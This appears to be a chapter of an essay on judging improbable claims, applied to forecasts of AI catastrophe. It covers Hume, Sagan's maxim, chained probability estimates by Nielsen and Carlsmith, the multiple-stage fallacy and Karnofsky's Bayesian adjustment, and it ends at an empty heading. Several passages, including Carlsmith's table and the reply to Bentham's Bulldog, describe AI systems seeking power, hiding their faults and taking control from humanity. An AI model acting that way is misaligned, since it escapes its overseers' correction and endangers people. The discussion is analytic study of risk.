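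The chapter also reports experiments on how often people are right when they sound certain. In one, people guessed which of two causes of death was more common and stated the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time, which would have justified odds of nine to one. Yudkowsky suggested that an expert who says "a million to one" without actuarial data or a precise, well-confirmed model should probably say something like twenty to one. He exempted lotteries, where the model is good and the tiny probabilities are correct.

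Twenty to one is a rough guess, and the experiment used questions on which newspaper coverage misleads people. Giving every odd disaster a 5% chance on this basis would be a mistake, because anyone can invent a hundred mutually exclusive disasters, and their probabilities can't total more than 100%. The experiments are a good reason to distrust confident claims that something is impossible, but they don't support belief in any particular catastrophe.

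Yudkowsky knew that his own side could misuse this material, and he warned that people who learn about biases tend to find them mainly in their opponents. As an example of his own overconfidence, he cited his earlier claim that AI had a 90% chance of arriving between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018. By 2006 he regarded that statement as "complete gibberish". He also imagined a critic complaining that a novel about an asteroid strike was extreme and apocalyptic. That might be a fair criticism of the novel, but only astronomy and the historical record can show how often asteroids strike. Likewise, calling the Institute's scenario science fiction, or calling its critics complacent, doesn't show how likely the scenario is.

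### Hume on miracles and marvels

The philosopher David Hume gave the best-known argument for rejecting a report because of what it reports. In *Of Miracles* (1748), he held that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. People trust witnesses because experience has shown that they are usually right, and trust the laws of nature because experience has shown no exceptions to them. When a witness reports a miracle, these two kinds of experience conflict, and people should follow the stronger. Testimony can therefore establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish".

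In Bayesian terms, a miracle has a very low prior and so needs a very high likelihood ratio. Richard Price, the minister who had Bayes's essay published after Bayes died, objected that people rightly believe testimony about very improbable events all the time. For example, suppose a newspaper prints the correct winning lottery number ten times out of eleven, and the lottery has a million tickets. Whatever number it prints had only a one-in-a-million chance of winning. Yet a reader should be about 91% confident in it, because a newspaper that made a mistake could have printed any of 999,999 wrong numbers and would very rarely have printed this one. The likelihood ratio is about ten million. A miracle story doesn't have such a high likelihood ratio, because it is just the kind of false story that people like to tell. Hume thought people enjoy surprise and wonder so much that they believe some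 stories more readily the more absurd they are.

Hume was less severe about marvels, which are merely far outside a person's experience, than about miracles, which break the laws of nature. His example of a marvel was frost. An Indian prince who had never been anywhere cold refused to believe the first reports of it, and Hume thought he reasoned correctly. Water does not thicken gradually as it cools, so nothing the prince had seen would have led him to expect ice. But he had never seen water in a Russian winter, so he could not reasonably be sure what it would do there. He was entitled to ask for strong testimony, but should have been persuaded if he received it.

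The Institute's claim is much more like the frost than like a miracle, because it concerns conditions that nobody has observed and breaks no known law. Hume thought that if writers in every language agreed that the whole Earth had been dark for eight days from 1 January 1600, philosophers should accept it and look for the cause, since many analogies make the decay and dissolution of nature probable. But he would not believe that Queen Elizabeth had died, been buried for a month and then returned to rule for three more years, even if historians agreed on it equally well.

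Even so, Hume's rule helps the Institute's supporters only to a limited extent, because he was weighing the reports of witnesses and nobody has witnessed an AI catastrophe. The evidence for one consists of arguments, and the prince's case suggests only that a listener should ask for good arguments and not refuse to hear them.

### What makes a claim extraordinary

The modern version of Hume's rule is "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised it in a 1979 book that discussed levitation, visits by alien spacecraft and the belief that razor blades stay sharp inside pyramids. According to *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (Deming, 2016), Sagan never defined "extraordinary". People have since used the word to mean improbable, unfamiliar or consequential, and the maxim is much better advice in some of these senses than in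 others.

Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence follows from Bayes' theorem if "extraordinary" means improbable. LessWrong's *Extraordinary evidence* came to define such evidence as whatever makes a highly unlikely event likely. Laplace, whom Deming counts among Sagan's forerunners, had in mind something like drawing the one black ball from an urn of a million. In this sense the maxim is true but not very helpful, because only someone who already knows that the prior is low can apply it.

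Arbital's *Extraordinary claims* proposes two features that give a claim a low prior: unsupported complexity and conflict with deep generalisations about how the world works. Its example is a person who knows the physics of carbon dioxide but has never seen a temperature record. For that person, the prediction that adding the gas will warm the Earth is an ordinary claim, because it follows from carbon dioxide behaving as it always has. The prediction may conflict with the observation that summers in some country have never been hotter than 30°C, but that regularity is shallower and depends partly on carbon dioxide.

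By this test, the claim that machines could outthink people is fairly ordinary, since it requires no new physics. The Institute's full scenario is less ordinary, because it adds many details about what the machines would want and could do. Critics could also dispute which generalisation is the deep one. The Institute's supporters would point out that brains obey physical laws, while sceptics would point out that new technologies have never escaped human control. Arbital's preference for regularities nearer the start of a causal chain is reasonable, but it works best for phenomena like infrared absorption, which physicists can measure precisely. Nobody has comparable measurements of intelligence or of what it can achieve.

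The maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is weakest when "extraordinary" means only unfamiliar. The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who published a similar saying before Sagan, defined the extraordinary as the unexpected, and conceded that what people find surprising depends on their background. Deming complained that scientists use the maxim in this sense to dismiss new work, and wanted to keep the word for claims that a massive number of observations directly contradict. A rock hanging in the air would qualify, but a flying machine would not have, even before the Wright brothers, because watching stones fall doesn't show that a machine with an engine and wings can't fly.

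His flying machine example is good, but his rule is too lenient. He held that if a new experiment differs from earlier failures in even one respect, the failures no longer count against it. Then a thousand failed attempts at cold fusion would not count against a single reported success in slightly different apparatus. Similar failures are weaker evidence than identical ones, but they are still evidence. A sceptical blog post, *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence* (2007), better explains when and why the maxim works. It bases the maxim partly on the premise that "we know stuff", meaning that science has built up centuries of reliable knowledge. The maxim should therefore be applied strictly to claims about levitation, where that knowledge is deep, and less strictly to claims about the abilities of machines that nobody has built.

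Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear war and climatic catastrophe*, also wrote that apocalyptic predictions need higher standards of evidence than claims with less at stake. He was introducing such a prediction himself, about the effects of nuclear war on the climate. Arbital rejects the idea that serious consequences make a claim less probable, because the amount of heat that carbon dioxide traps does not depend on how expensive the policy response would be. High stakes do make it worth gathering more evidence. For example, someone buying a house in San Francisco for millions of dollars will have a third party check the title, even though there is nothing improbable about a person owning a house there.

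Another defense of Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence is that people who predict disasters get attention, so they may predict them on weak grounds. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in 2007. Yudkowsky thought the maxim was appropriate when a claim has a very low prior, and Hanson thought it was appropriate whenever people too easily claim more than their evidence supports. Hanson worked out the difference in *A Model of Extraordinary Claims*, where he imagined someone who receives a noisy signal about the size of the next disaster and gains from both being accurate and announcing a big one. A listener should reduce the announced size because the speaker wants attention, and because large disasters are rarer than small ones, so an error is more likely to have made a small one look large.

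In this model, a listener discounts every warning by the same total factor, however unlikely the disaster. If the factor is ten, a warning of a thousand deaths is reduced to a hundred, and a warning of a billion deaths to a hundred million. A listener who accepted the model would therefore still be very worried by some warnings. Hanson believed that the desire for attention was the larger problem in practice, but acknowledged that he had not shown it.

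### When people may stop at "that's absurd"

Nobody can investigate everything, so people have to dismiss some claims without investigating them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who takes the risk from AI seriously, defended doing so in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*. He had made fun of Neom, a Saudi plan for a building as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland, and a reader asked whether he was showing absurdity bias.

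Alexander answered that every argument relies on absurdity somewhere. If he calculated that Neom would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the Saudis cannot build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could check their past projects, but then he would be assuming that they have not secretly developed amazing construction technology. At some point he has to call an idea too silly to check. He thought it was fine to stop as soon as the readers agree in a blog post, but not when people really are divided. He remembered looking for replies to a book that defended extrasensory perception and finding only sceptics who laughed at it, which didn't help him learn what was wrong with the studies.

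This problem is harder for a person thinking alone. Alexander argued that Yudkowsky's three situations are little help because they mostly concern people who already have the facts that should change their minds, and don't tell anyone whether to look for such facts. He offered what he called parts of a mediocre answer. He suggested that people record their predictions, because if things they call 1% likely keep happening a third of the time, they are dismissing ideas too soon. He also said they should look again when someone they trust asks them to, and occasionally do a thorough check of something they are already certain of.

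Alexander also recommended asking why a claim has come up. People can dismiss without argument the idea that a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, because nobody had a reason to suggest that number. Neom deserved a little more thought, because the Saudi government was proposing to spend $500 billion on it. Alexander attributed the proposal to the king's megalomania and people's fear of disagreeing with him. He admitted that he disliked arguments that explain why people hold a belief but don't show that it is wrong.

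A sceptic can explain the Institute in the same way, by pointing to the pleasure of wonder that Hume described or to the attention that interested Hanson. If the explanation is correct, intelligent people's belief in the danger is weaker evidence for it, since they might have believed in it even if it were not real. But the explanation does not change the prior. De Forest had stock to sell, which was a good reason to distrust his word but did not affect whether radio could carry a voice across the Atlantic.

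## Multiplying the steps of a scenario

The Institute predicts a chain of events, all of which have to happen for the catastrophe to occur. Forecasters often estimate the probability of each step in such a chain and multiply the estimates. In the debate over the Institute, this method persuaded some people to take the danger seriously and gave others a reason to dismiss it.

### Nielsen's calculation

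Nielsen applied the method to the Singularity, an idea he took from a 1993 essay by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. He split it into three events. In event A, people build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years. In event B, those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence until they far exceed human beings. In event C, the Singularity itself, this transforms the world so completely that the human era ends. C can happen only if B does, and B only if A does, so:

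p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

Here p(B|A) means the probability of B given that A happens. The equation follows from the definition of conditional probability, so people who disagree about the Singularity can only disagree about the probabilities they put into it.

Nielsen asked what range of probabilities a reasonable person could defend, rather than arguing for particular numbers. By a reasonable person he meant someone who admits how little anyone understands about brains and intelligence. He allowed anything from 0.1 to 0.9 for A. Defending 0.01 would require a deep insight into how human thought differs from computation, and he believed nobody had one. Anyone who said 0.99 would be ignoring unknown obstacles and a chance of at least a few percent that civilisation suffers a major setback within the century. He used the same range for B and a slightly narrower one for C, and also gave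 a set of more moderate ranges.

| View | A | B, given A | C, given B | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reasonable | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Moderate, low end | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.2% |
| Moderate, high end | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 51% |
| Highest reasonable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 73% |

Nielsen was struck by the lowest figure, one chance in 500. It is small, but he thought it was close to a serious possibility, and reaching it requires an extreme position on all three steps. He concluded that anyone who dismisses the Singularity should give a deep and carefully argued account of why it won't happen. People who call it nonsense implicitly give it a very low probability, which he did not think they could justify.

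A Singularity could change the world completely without killing anyone, so the probability of the catastrophe the Institute warns about also depends on how likely a Singularity is to cause it. One commenter guessed that a Singularity would have a 1% to 50% chance of wiping out most life on Earth. Multiplying this by a 1% to 50% chance of a Singularity gives a range of 0.01% to 25%.

### How the number of steps changes the answer

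Other commenters objected that the result depends on how many steps the forecaster chooses to name. One proposed adding a step between B and C in which the superintelligent computers take an interest in the physical world instead of retreating into virtual worlds of their own. Nielsen had allowed 0.2 to 0.9 for the whole move from B to C. If each half gets that same range, the range for the whole move becomes 0.04 to 0.81, and the lowest reasonable probability of the Singularity falls from 0.2% to 0.04%, even though only the description has changed.

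This table shows how quickly the effect grows when a forecaster splits a single event into more steps and gives each one a range of 0.2 to 0.9.

| Number of steps | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% |
| 2 | 4% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 73% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 35% |

Someone who never assigns a single step a probability above 90% can't be more than 35% confident in any scenario described in ten steps, however likely the scenario really is.

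Nielsen replied that the numbers in a chain must be consistent with each other. If the range for the move from B to C is 0.2 to 0.9, and that move is split into two equally likely steps, each step must have a range of about 0.45 to 0.95. A forecaster can also check a chain by multiplying a few neighbouring steps and asking whether the result is believable. The commenter had offered a longer chain, with separate steps for inventing the software, building the hardware, getting permission to run it and letting it run for long enough. Nielsen pointed out that low estimates for these steps would imply that, even after someone designed a working AI, there was a 99% probability that nobody would ever properly run it. He did not believe any reasonable person would accept that.

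Nielsen's check is good, but using it means accepting part of the objection. A range of 0.1 to 0.9 can't be the right way to express ignorance about every step, because the same ignorance would then give different answers depending on how the event is described. His ranges are only as good as his judgement that each of these three steps, rather than each step in some finer division, is about that uncertain.

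Another reader worried that the method would give a respectable probability to any nonsense that nobody can disprove, such as the philosopher Bertrand Russell's teapot in space. Nielsen answered that a teapot orbiting Saturn deserves a very low probability because people know a lot about how it would have to get there. It would need to travel on one of the few spacecraft sent to Saturn, and engineers control their weight so tightly that they would notice a teapot. He wanted people who dismiss the Singularity to make a similarly detailed argument.

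### Why detailed stories seem likely

Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky found that people often make the opposite mistake and judge a long scenario more probable than one of its steps. They called this the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). It is a fallacy because A happens whenever A and B both happen, so the two together can't be more probable than A alone.

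They ran one of their experiments on 115 professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The analysts rated the more detailed story more than three times as likely, although it could come true only if the simpler one did too. The invasion gave them a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to believe.

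A possible explanation is that people take "probable" to mean something like "plausible". *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on LessWrong, describes an experiment that avoids the word. Subjects chose a sequence of colours and won $25 if it appeared in a series of rolls of a die with green and red faces. One sequence was another with an extra green at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one did too. About two-thirds chose the longer one, which contained a larger share of the die's more common colour.

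Yudkowsky had used this research against other futurists. In *Burdensome Details*, he imagines someone predicting that China will start an arms race, and interrupts to ask how the speaker knows it will be China. He advises removing every unnecessary detail from a forecast, since each one makes it less likely to come true. Critics thought the Institute should apply this advice to its own scenario.

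### Karnofsky's objection

Karnofsky argued in 2012 that the Institute's scenario was "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears at first glance". He particularly doubted one hidden step, a sudden jump from the computers of the day to one that outdoes humans at everything. Computers already beat people at some tasks. If the list of those tasks kept growing gradually, specialised AI programs might change the world, or help people prepare for AGI, so much that any theory of Friendliness developed beforehand would be useless. In his 2011 conversation with Tallinn, he had compared some of the Institute's work to trying to design Facebook before the Internet existed.

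He thought that even if there was a sudden jump, "intelligent" and "Friendly" might turn out to be the same thing in practice. As far as he knew, the programmers of IBM's question-answering system Watson could judge its intelligence only by checking whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give. A program that did unhelpful things would simply have counted as a bad program. He thought it more than 90% likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up seeming nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

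Karnofsky's figure is an estimate of whether one organisation's theory would matter, not a 90% chance that AI will be safe. He also thought that if the Institute switched on an AGI it believed to be Friendly, the chance of a disastrous outcome was over 90%. He had other doubts about how soon AGI would come, how powerful it would be and whether it would attack people instead of bargaining with them. But he wrote that if those had been his only objections, he would have found the scenario likely enough to justify investing in the work.

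Muehlhauser answered that the case for the Institute needed fewer steps than Karnofsky supposed. Machines will eventually do most tasks, they will not necessarily do what people want, and research begun now can improve the odds. None of this requires a sudden jump. The Institute also wanted to train a team of experts who could change direction as AI developed, so its plan did not depend on a single theory. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of irrelevance, but the shorter argument supports only studying the problem. It does not show that an AGI would wipe out humanity unless someone took great care.

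### Many routes to one outcome

Muehlhauser and Salamon had already argued, in their 2012 paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, that people who multiply the steps of a scenario often overlook other routes to the same outcome. They thought an intelligence explosion was fairly probable because, like the evolution of eyes or the emergence of markets, it could happen in many ways. Researchers might write better algorithms, for example, or copy the workings of a human brain. If three independent routes each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. They noted that people tend to underestimate the probability of such "disjunctive" events.

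Kruel disputed this in *Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, using the example of Mary, who will buy something at the supermarket if she is hungry, is thirsty or needs a coffee machine. Having several possible reasons makes the purchase look very likely, but it also requires that Mary has money, that the shop is open and that she is a human rather than a dog, which the example doesn't specify. He argued that the Institute's many routes to disaster similarly all assume that AGI is possible and that it can improve itself explosively. If a condition that all the routes share has a 10% chance of being true, their combined probability can't exceed 10%, however many routes there are.

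He was right about shared conditions, but he did not say how probable these were. A commenter noted that any claim of this kind can be rewritten as a list of alternatives or as a list of requirements, so the form of the argument does not determine how probable the claim is. Another tried to list the steps that the danger requires, found four, and gave each of the first three a probability of at least 98%. *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, a later essay on the same forum, listed premises and called the case "strongly conjunctive". Its list was for the claim that the Institute was a good charity to support, which needs more premises than the claim that AI is dangerous.

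Karnofsky himself acknowledged the difficulty in 2011, when he told Tallinn that anyone can rephrase a prediction to sound like the product of indefinitely many conditions.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky later gave the name "multiple stage fallacy" to the mistake of splitting an event into stages, multiplying their probabilities and trusting the small result. *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and therefore about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied at best a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75%.

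Yudkowsky thought the main error was judging later stages without imagining how much the forecaster would learn from success in the earlier ones. Suppose a forecaster thinks a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each of five stages, or weak, with a 10% chance at each. Before the race, the candidate has a 50% chance of passing any given stage, and multiplying 50% by itself for all five stages gives 3%. But a strong candidate passes all five 59% of the time and a weak one almost never does, so the correct answer is about 30%. Passing the first stage is nine times as likely for a strong candidate as for a weak one, so it raises the chance of passing the second from 50% to 82%.

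Forecasters can also forget that a stage may be avoidable. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, and Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. People tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, especially if they have read about overconfidence, so a sceptic can push the product towards zero by asking about more and more stages. The market's 75% was roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates multiplied by a 90% chance of then getting through the convention, and someone trained to distrust high numbers might have refused to give either figure.

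Yudkowsky called the method doomed and advised people not to use it. His other example was an estimate by Jeff Kaufman, a blogger, of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. For example, he had thought it unlikely that simulating a frozen person's brain would be too expensive, because a society that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. He admitted that it is hard to imagine a surprising success vividly enough, and that in his first version the steps labelled "other" had added up to a 75% chance of failure. But he wrote that businesses routinely estimate how many people will get through each stage of a sale, and do much better that way than by guessing the total.

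Kaufman's case for keeping the method was stronger than the case for abandoning it. Two examples chosen because they seemed to fail are weak evidence of how often the method fails, and a single occurrence of an event does not refute a forecast that gave it a 2% chance. *Multiple stage fallacy* concedes that Silver's low starting estimate may have been reasonable. But the businesses in Kaufman's example can count how many customers reach each stage and correct their estimates, which nobody can do for cryonics or an AI catastrophe.

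The same errors can also make a total too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes this point about arguments like Muehlhauser and Salamon's. If an outcome has ten independent routes, each with a 2% chance, the chance of at least one occurring is 18%. A forecaster who gives each route 10% because that seems modest will get 65%.

### Larger models

Yudkowsky wrote that he had never used this style of reasoning, but some of his colleagues had built a web application that broke a forecast into parts. The application, The Uncertain Future, helped people work out when to expect human-level AI. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) presented it in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, where they complained that the best-known futurists each told a single story and rarely attached probabilities to it.

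The application asked users separate questions. How long would computer chips keep improving at their historical rate? How much computation would it take to model a brain? How likely was a nuclear war or another disaster that would disrupt research? For each question, users drew a curve showing how probable they found each possible answer, and they could consult experts' opinions beside the questions they knew little about. The application then combined the curves into a probability distribution for the arrival date of human-level AI.

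Many users found that they had given less than half of their total probability to the future they considered most likely. Rayhawk and colleagues also hoped that two people who disagreed about AI could find out which question divided them. This design avoids some problems of a simple chain, since delays and alternative outcomes stay in the calculation instead of counting as failures. However, the numbers still came from users' judgement, and the model's structure was fixed in advance. The Uncertain Future's list of common questions included what would happen if a user entered 5% and the real probability was one in a million. The application also stopped at the arrival of AI, so it gave no estimate of whether AI would be dangerous.

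In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of a catastrophe by 2070 in six steps, each conditional on the ones before it.

| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can feasibly build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand the value of power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
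| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that people would still want to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of the systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5% |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

No step looks extreme, and the total is about one in twenty. The total is sensitive to small changes in the steps. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises it to 12%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. When Open Philanthropy asked reviewers for their own estimates, the philosopher David Thorstad arrived at 0.00002% and Soares at more than 77%. Listing the steps helped show where the reviewers disagreed, but it did not bring them closer to agreement.

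In 2025 the philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, by splitting its scenario into five steps. He gave a 90% chance that people will build superintelligent AI, a 30% chance that ordinary training will fail to make it safe, and a 30% chance that further research will fail too. He gave a 40% chance that no early disaster will frighten people into stopping, and an 80% chance that the AI will be able to defeat humanity. The product of the five probabilities is 2.6%.

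Yudkowsky's warning applies to the middle three steps. If ordinary training fails, the problem is probably harder than Bentham's Bulldog expected, so research is more likely to fail too. An AI that is still unsafe after both attempts may also be good at hiding its faults, which makes an early warning less likely. Raising the chance that research fails and the chance that no warning comes to 60% each would triple his total, to about 8%, which is still far below the near-certainty in the book's title.

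## Adjusting rough estimates of very large benefits

Some of the Institute's supporters thought that any chance of preventing human extinction, however small, justified the cost. Karnofsky answered them in 2011 with a statistical argument for giving very little weight to rough estimates of enormous benefits.

### The argument from a tiny chance

Karnofsky had met many people who believed that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best ones to support. They thought humanity was so valuable that "any imaginable probability of success" would give these charities a higher expected value than any others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that about 10⁵² people could live full lives if humanity spreads to other stars and learns to run human minds on computers. If he is right, a donation that lowers the risk of extinction by one part in 10¹⁷ saves an expected 10³⁵ lives.

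In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews objected that the donation might instead lower the risk by about one part in 10⁶⁶, in which case it would save far less than one life. He didn't believe anyone understood the risk well enough to know which figure was closer to the truth.

Alexander replied in *Stop Adding Zeroes*, on his blog Slate Star Codex, that nobody should ever use a probability as small as 10⁻⁶⁶. He imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. The researcher then learns from a newspaper that the presidential election was tied and that he has won the lottery for the second time in a row. Alexander put the chance of all this at roughly one in 10⁶⁵. He thought no one could seriously believe that a donation was ten times less likely than that to help prevent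 a catastrophe.

His story is a good reason to reject Matthews's number, but it also shows the flaw in the argument from a tiny chance. With 10⁵² lives at stake, almost any project that might affect the distant future looks excellent, however badly it is run. Alexander wrote that people worried about AI generally agreed that the argument was philosophically shaky, and that they didn't depend on it or use it very often.

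Salamon made a much less extreme estimate in a talk at a Singularity Summit. As Steven Kaas reported in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* (2013), she calculated that research on the risk from AI would save eight expected lives per dollar, counting only people already alive. With a population of about seven billion, each dollar would lower the chance of everyone dying by roughly one in a billion, and a million dollars would lower it by about a tenth of a percentage point. Kaas assumed that international aid saves a life for about $1,000, which would make research on AI risk about 8,000 times as effective per dollar.

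### What the Institute's leaders believed

Yudkowsky and Vassar also rejected arguments that rely on a tiny chance of a very large benefit. But Yudkowsky thought critics were wrong to assume that any argument with large stakes must rely on a small probability. He named this mistake the "Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy" in a 2009 essay with that title. Pascal's Wager is the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because an eternity in heaven outweighs anything they give up by believing.

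Yudkowsky thought Pascal's Wager fails because the Christian God is a complicated hypothesis with a tiny probability, and because other gods, just as improbable, might punish people for the same belief, not because the promised reward is large. But when people heard that cryonics might give them a thousand extra years of life, they called it Pascal's Wager without checking for either flaw. They reasoned that such a large payoff would justify cryonics even if the probability were tiny, and then concluded that the probability was tiny. Yudkowsky repeated the point in 2013: "PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS".

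After the mathematician John Baez interviewed him for a blog, Yudkowsky wrote in the discussion that the odds of badly made AI wiping out humanity were "easily larger than 10%". He said that if someone could show they were below 1%, he would set AI aside and work on other neglected dangers, such as nanotechnology. In the essay *Being Half-Rational About Pascal’s Wager is Even Worse*, he wrote that anyone who plans their life around a one in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail.

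In the interview itself, Yudkowsky told Baez that a large chance of saving 95% rather than 80% of the world's species this century could hardly compete with "tiny probabilities" of deciding whether intelligent life survives. This sounds very much like the argument he rejected, and Baez seems to have understood it that way. In the comments on *John Baez Interviews with Eliezer (Parts 2 and 3)*, Baez compared a tiny chance of doing enormous good, for example by working on Friendly AI, with a high chance of doing a little good by teaching mathematics. He said he might choose teaching, and that neither choice had to be irrational.

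A reader objected that anyone who chooses consistently is maximizing the expected value of something, even if it isn't the number of lives saved. Baez answered that the theorem behind this objection assumes people can list and rank their options, which they can't do when they choose a career.

Some of the confusion comes from mixing up two probabilities. The chance that AI will destroy humanity could be 10% while the chance that one person's work or donation will prevent it is tiny. Kaas pointed out that the same is true of a single donation to a political campaign or medical research, and that people don't consider those donations irrational. The comparison is fair if the effort as a whole has a reasonable chance of success. Yudkowsky's 10% does not establish that, because it estimates the danger, not the Institute's ability to reduce it.

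### Karnofsky's Bayesian adjustment

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell blog, 2011), Karnofsky criticised people who multiply several rough guesses to estimate a project's value and then act on the result. They often admit that the estimate is unreliable but defend it as unbiased, meaning that it is as likely to be too low as too high.

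Karnofsky thought this defense was not good enough. Suppose a man can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that the same money would save two lives if he gave it to medical research. If he took his guess literally, he would let the child drown. Karnofsky also worried that charities would have no reason to publish details of their work if donors gave a vague estimate as much weight as a careful one.

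His simplest example was choosing a restaurant. Most people would trust an average of 4.75 stars from 200 reviews more than an average of five stars from three reviews. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate had a formula for such cases:

adjusted rating = (v × R + m × C) / (v + m)

Here v is the number of reviews, R is their average, C is the average for all beers on the site (3.66 at the time) and m is a constant the site had set at 10. The formula in effect gives every beer ten extra reviews with a score of C. With the same settings, the restaurant with three reviews would get 3.97 stars and the one with 200 reviews would get 4.70.

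Nobody has 200 reviews of a plan to save the world, so Karnofsky needed another way to measure how reliable an estimate is. Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. The model assumes that the true values of possible actions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. (The standard deviation measures how widely the values are spread.) Someone estimates that one action has a value of X, and the error in that estimate is also normal, with standard deviation e. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of a true value v is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of getting the estimate X if v is correct:

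exp(−(v − m)² / 2s²) × exp(−(X − v)² / 2e²)

The product is another bell curve, so its mean is at its peak. At the peak, a small change in v raises one factor by the same proportion as it lowers the other, which gives (v − m)/s² = (X − v)/e². Solving for v:

posterior mean = (m/s² + X/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

The adjusted estimate is the average of the prior mean and the rough estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation). The less reliable the rough estimate, the closer the adjusted estimate stays to the prior mean.

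Karnofsky used a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which reduces the formula to X/(e² + 1). An estimate of 10 is then worth 5 if its error is 1, but only 1 if its error is 3. He also considered an estimate so rough that the right answer could easily be zero or twice as much. He gave it an error of X, the same size as the estimate itself:

posterior mean = X / (X² + 1)

| Estimate, with an error of the same size | Value after adjustment |
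|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 |

Under this formula, a claim of a million is worth less than a claim of ten. Defenders of enormous estimates often say that even if their analysis is 99.99% likely to be worthless, the remaining 0.01% chance still leaves a great deal of value. For a claim of a million, that chance would leave 100, which is 100 million times more than Karnofsky's formula allows. He thought his formula also explained why people should ignore Pascal's mugging, the stranger's baseless threat of enormous harm.

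The striking part of this result depends on Karnofsky's assumption that the error grows as fast as the estimate. If the error stays at 10, an estimate of 100 shrinks to about 1 and an estimate of 1,000 to about 10, so the larger estimate is still larger after adjustment. His assumption is reasonable for a stranger who can make up any number, but less so for a calculation whose result is large only because the disaster would kill many people.

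An estimate also becomes more credible if independent evidence supports it. Suppose ten people each make an estimate of 10 with an error of 10. If their errors are unrelated, averaging the estimates reduces the variance of the error to a tenth, and the adjusted value rises from 0.1 to 0.9. With a hundred such estimates, it would be 5. Karnofsky therefore put much more weight on conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis supported, and he developed the idea in a later GiveWell post, *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*.

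He did not want donors to use the formula on real charities, because they would have to choose a reference class and he could not say whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with all charities. He preferred to rely on intuition, which he thought drew on far more information than he could write down, though he admitted that people can use intuition as an excuse to believe what they like. He was more confident in his informal objections than in the mathematics, and said he would probably keep them even if the mathematics was flawed.

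Readers of the post mostly accepted the need for some adjustment but argued about its size. The philosopher Toby Ord, of the charity-advice group Giving What We Can, compared the adjustment to interpreting a high score on an intelligence test. Someone who scores 150 will probably score lower on the next test, because scores that high are rare and luck probably helped. But he did not think a normal distribution was right for Pascal's mugging.

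Another reader, David Barry, showed how much the result depends on how widely charities differ in effectiveness. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for treating a parasitic disease and assumed that this figure was typical of the best 5% of charities doing such work. If the middle 95% of them differ by a factor of 10,000, the typical charity saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ only by a factor of ten, the typical cost is about $260.

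### The optimizer's curse

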